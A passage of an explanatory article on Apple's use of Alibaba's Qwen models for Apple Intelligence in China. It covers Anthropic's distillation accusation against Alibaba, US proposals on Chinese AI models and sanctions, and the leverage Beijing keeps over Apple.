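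Even if all of Anthropic's claims are true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Qwen improved. TNW's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign concentrated on software engineering and multi-step tasks. Those abilities matter less for planning a trip with Siri than for a programming tool. Nobody has shown that the Qwen models on iPhones contain anything taken from Claude.

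By mid-July, Alibaba had banned its employees from using Anthropic's tools, Tolomia noted in its report on Apple's clearance. Anthropic did not sell Claude to Chinese companies, so the ban suggests that some employees had found a way around Anthropic's restrictions. The ban could have protected Alibaba against further accusations or leaks of its code to an American company.

### What Congress and the White House are considering

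American companies are free to use Chinese AI models, and many do so to save money. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has publicly praised the savings, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service.

In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees began to investigate this trend. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba among the developers of concern. In a letter to Airbnb, published by the House Select Committee on China, the chairmen objected to the risks for Airbnb's "American customers". Airbnb replied months later that it ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a few Chinese ones through American providers that kept the data separate.

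The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee published their findings on 20 November (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). In the foreword, they compare Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that a model is harder to remove because developers can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

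The comparison doesn't fit Apple's deal well. Apple isn't building Qwen into American networks, and users in China can leave it switched off. Apple could replace Qwen with a model from Baidu or another company without redesigning the iPhone, though finding a replacement that isn't Chinese would be much harder.

The proposals differ in how close they come to Apple:

| Measure | Latest known stage | Would it reach Qwen on iPhones in China? |
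|---|---|---|
| Requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI | under discussion in the administration in November | perhaps, but Apple has already announced it |
| Bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | advanced in Congress by early September | no |
| Barring Chinese models from work on federal contracts | recommended by the House chairmen in November | no, if it covers only the contract work |
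| Broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models | requested by Senator Tom Cotton in July | possibly, depending on the wording |
| Remote Access Security Act | in committee in June | no |

The Trump administration is considering a plan to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, which is meant to embarrass them out of using the models without banning them. Companies such as Airbnb would have to post the disclosure on their websites, three people told Reuters in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was not clear whether the idea had much support. Apple would have little to fear from the plan, since it announced its work with Qwen on its Chinese website.

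The bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would also rely on publicity and encouragement. According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the House report makes 12 recommendations, including the federal contract ban, a ban on Chinese models in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and a requirement to record which models a product contains.

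The effect of any rule for government contractors on Apple would depend on its wording. A rule that barred Chinese models only from government work would not affect Siri in China. If the rule covered everything a contractor does anywhere, Apple might have to choose between selling to the American government and offering Qwen in China. Cotton's letter to the commerce secretary, reported in IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*, called for broader restrictions on contractors, though his stated concern was American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models.

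The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government control foreign access to advanced American technology through cloud services, which current export rules largely do not cover. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, said of Claude in Osmonbekov's *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026), "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." The bill could make it harder for Alibaba to train better models, but it would not stop Apple from using them.

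Sanctions on Alibaba itself would threaten the deal far more than any of these proposals. In 2025 the Trump administration discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from doing business with American companies. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could impose sanctions on Chinese companies found guilty of stealing American technology through distillation. The Treasury's toughest sanctions forbid Americans to deal with a company at all, so if they were imposed on Alibaba, Apple would have to switch Qwen off.

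The US government has so far avoided such steps. It held off on putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, even after an interagency committee judged the company a security risk, because the Commerce Department did not want to increase tensions with Beijing. Sanctions on Alibaba, a much larger company, would be a bigger provocation.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued that the United States should not block Chinese models, according to TNW's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*. Even the House Select Committee on China accepts part of the case against a simple ban. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), it asks whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and it wants an American alternative. An American model would still have to pass the CAC's tests before Apple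 could use it in China.

Since July, lawmakers have put more visible pressure on Apple over memory chips than over Qwen. Nusca reported that on 30 July a group of them urged Tim Cook not to buy from the Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC. They had reason to expect some success, because in 2022 Apple had dropped a plan to buy from YMTC under similar pressure. But Apple can buy memory from South Korean or American companies, whereas no American chatbot is available to replace Qwen in China.

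### Why Beijing might have let Apple in

The Chinese government has not explained why it cleared Apple Intelligence, so its motives can only be inferred, but the terms favoured it. Apple filed its service with the CAC, accepted the content rules and sent its users to Chinese companies for the functions it could not provide itself. In return, Apple could offer features that were two years old and mostly already available from Chinese phone makers.

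Apple's choice of Qwen gives Alibaba a famous customer and helps the Chinese government promote wider use of Chinese AI, even though the service itself stays in China. The House chairmen quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Refusing Apple would also have had drawbacks for China. Apple's suppliers employ large numbers of people there, and a permanent refusal would have shown other foreign companies that even having a local partner was not enough to get approval. Clearing Samsung on the same day made the decision look like a general policy rather than a favour to one American company.

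By contrast, Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, according to TNW. The two decisions are compatible because Meta would have taken over a Chinese company's engineers and technology, while Apple brings customers to Chinese technology and leaves Alibaba under Chinese control. The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This is consistent with a policy of selling Chinese AI to Americans while keeping the companies and the best technology at home, but two decisions and an unconfirmed plan are limited evidence of such a policy.

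### What power Beijing keeps over Apple

Apple made almost a fifth of its sales in China in 2025, so it has a lot to lose there. Before the AI launch, the Chinese government had shown that it could pressure foreign technology companies without shutting them out of the market. In 2022 it told government agencies to replace foreign computers and software, and officials have at times kept Tesla's cars out of sensitive areas, as Fortune (2023) noted in an article about restrictions on iPhones.

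Apple Intelligence gives the authorities more ways to do this. If the CAC finds that the service has broken the content rules, it can demand changes or suspend it. Losing Qwen alone would be awkward for Apple but manageable. Losing the filing for Apple's own models would also take away the writing tools, translation and photo features, after customers had started to rely on them.

If Washington imposed sanctions on Alibaba, Apple would have to find another Chinese partner and ask Chinese authorities to approve it at a time when they had a reason to retaliate against an American company. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has already responded to the disclosure plan, a much milder measure, by saying that Beijing will "resolutely safeguard" the interests of Chinese businesses.

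The Chinese authorities can put pressure on Apple by delaying new approvals, without withdrawing any they have granted or refusing an application. Siri AI and the Vision Pro still need clearance, and Apple knows from the long wait for the first features how much a delay can hurt it.
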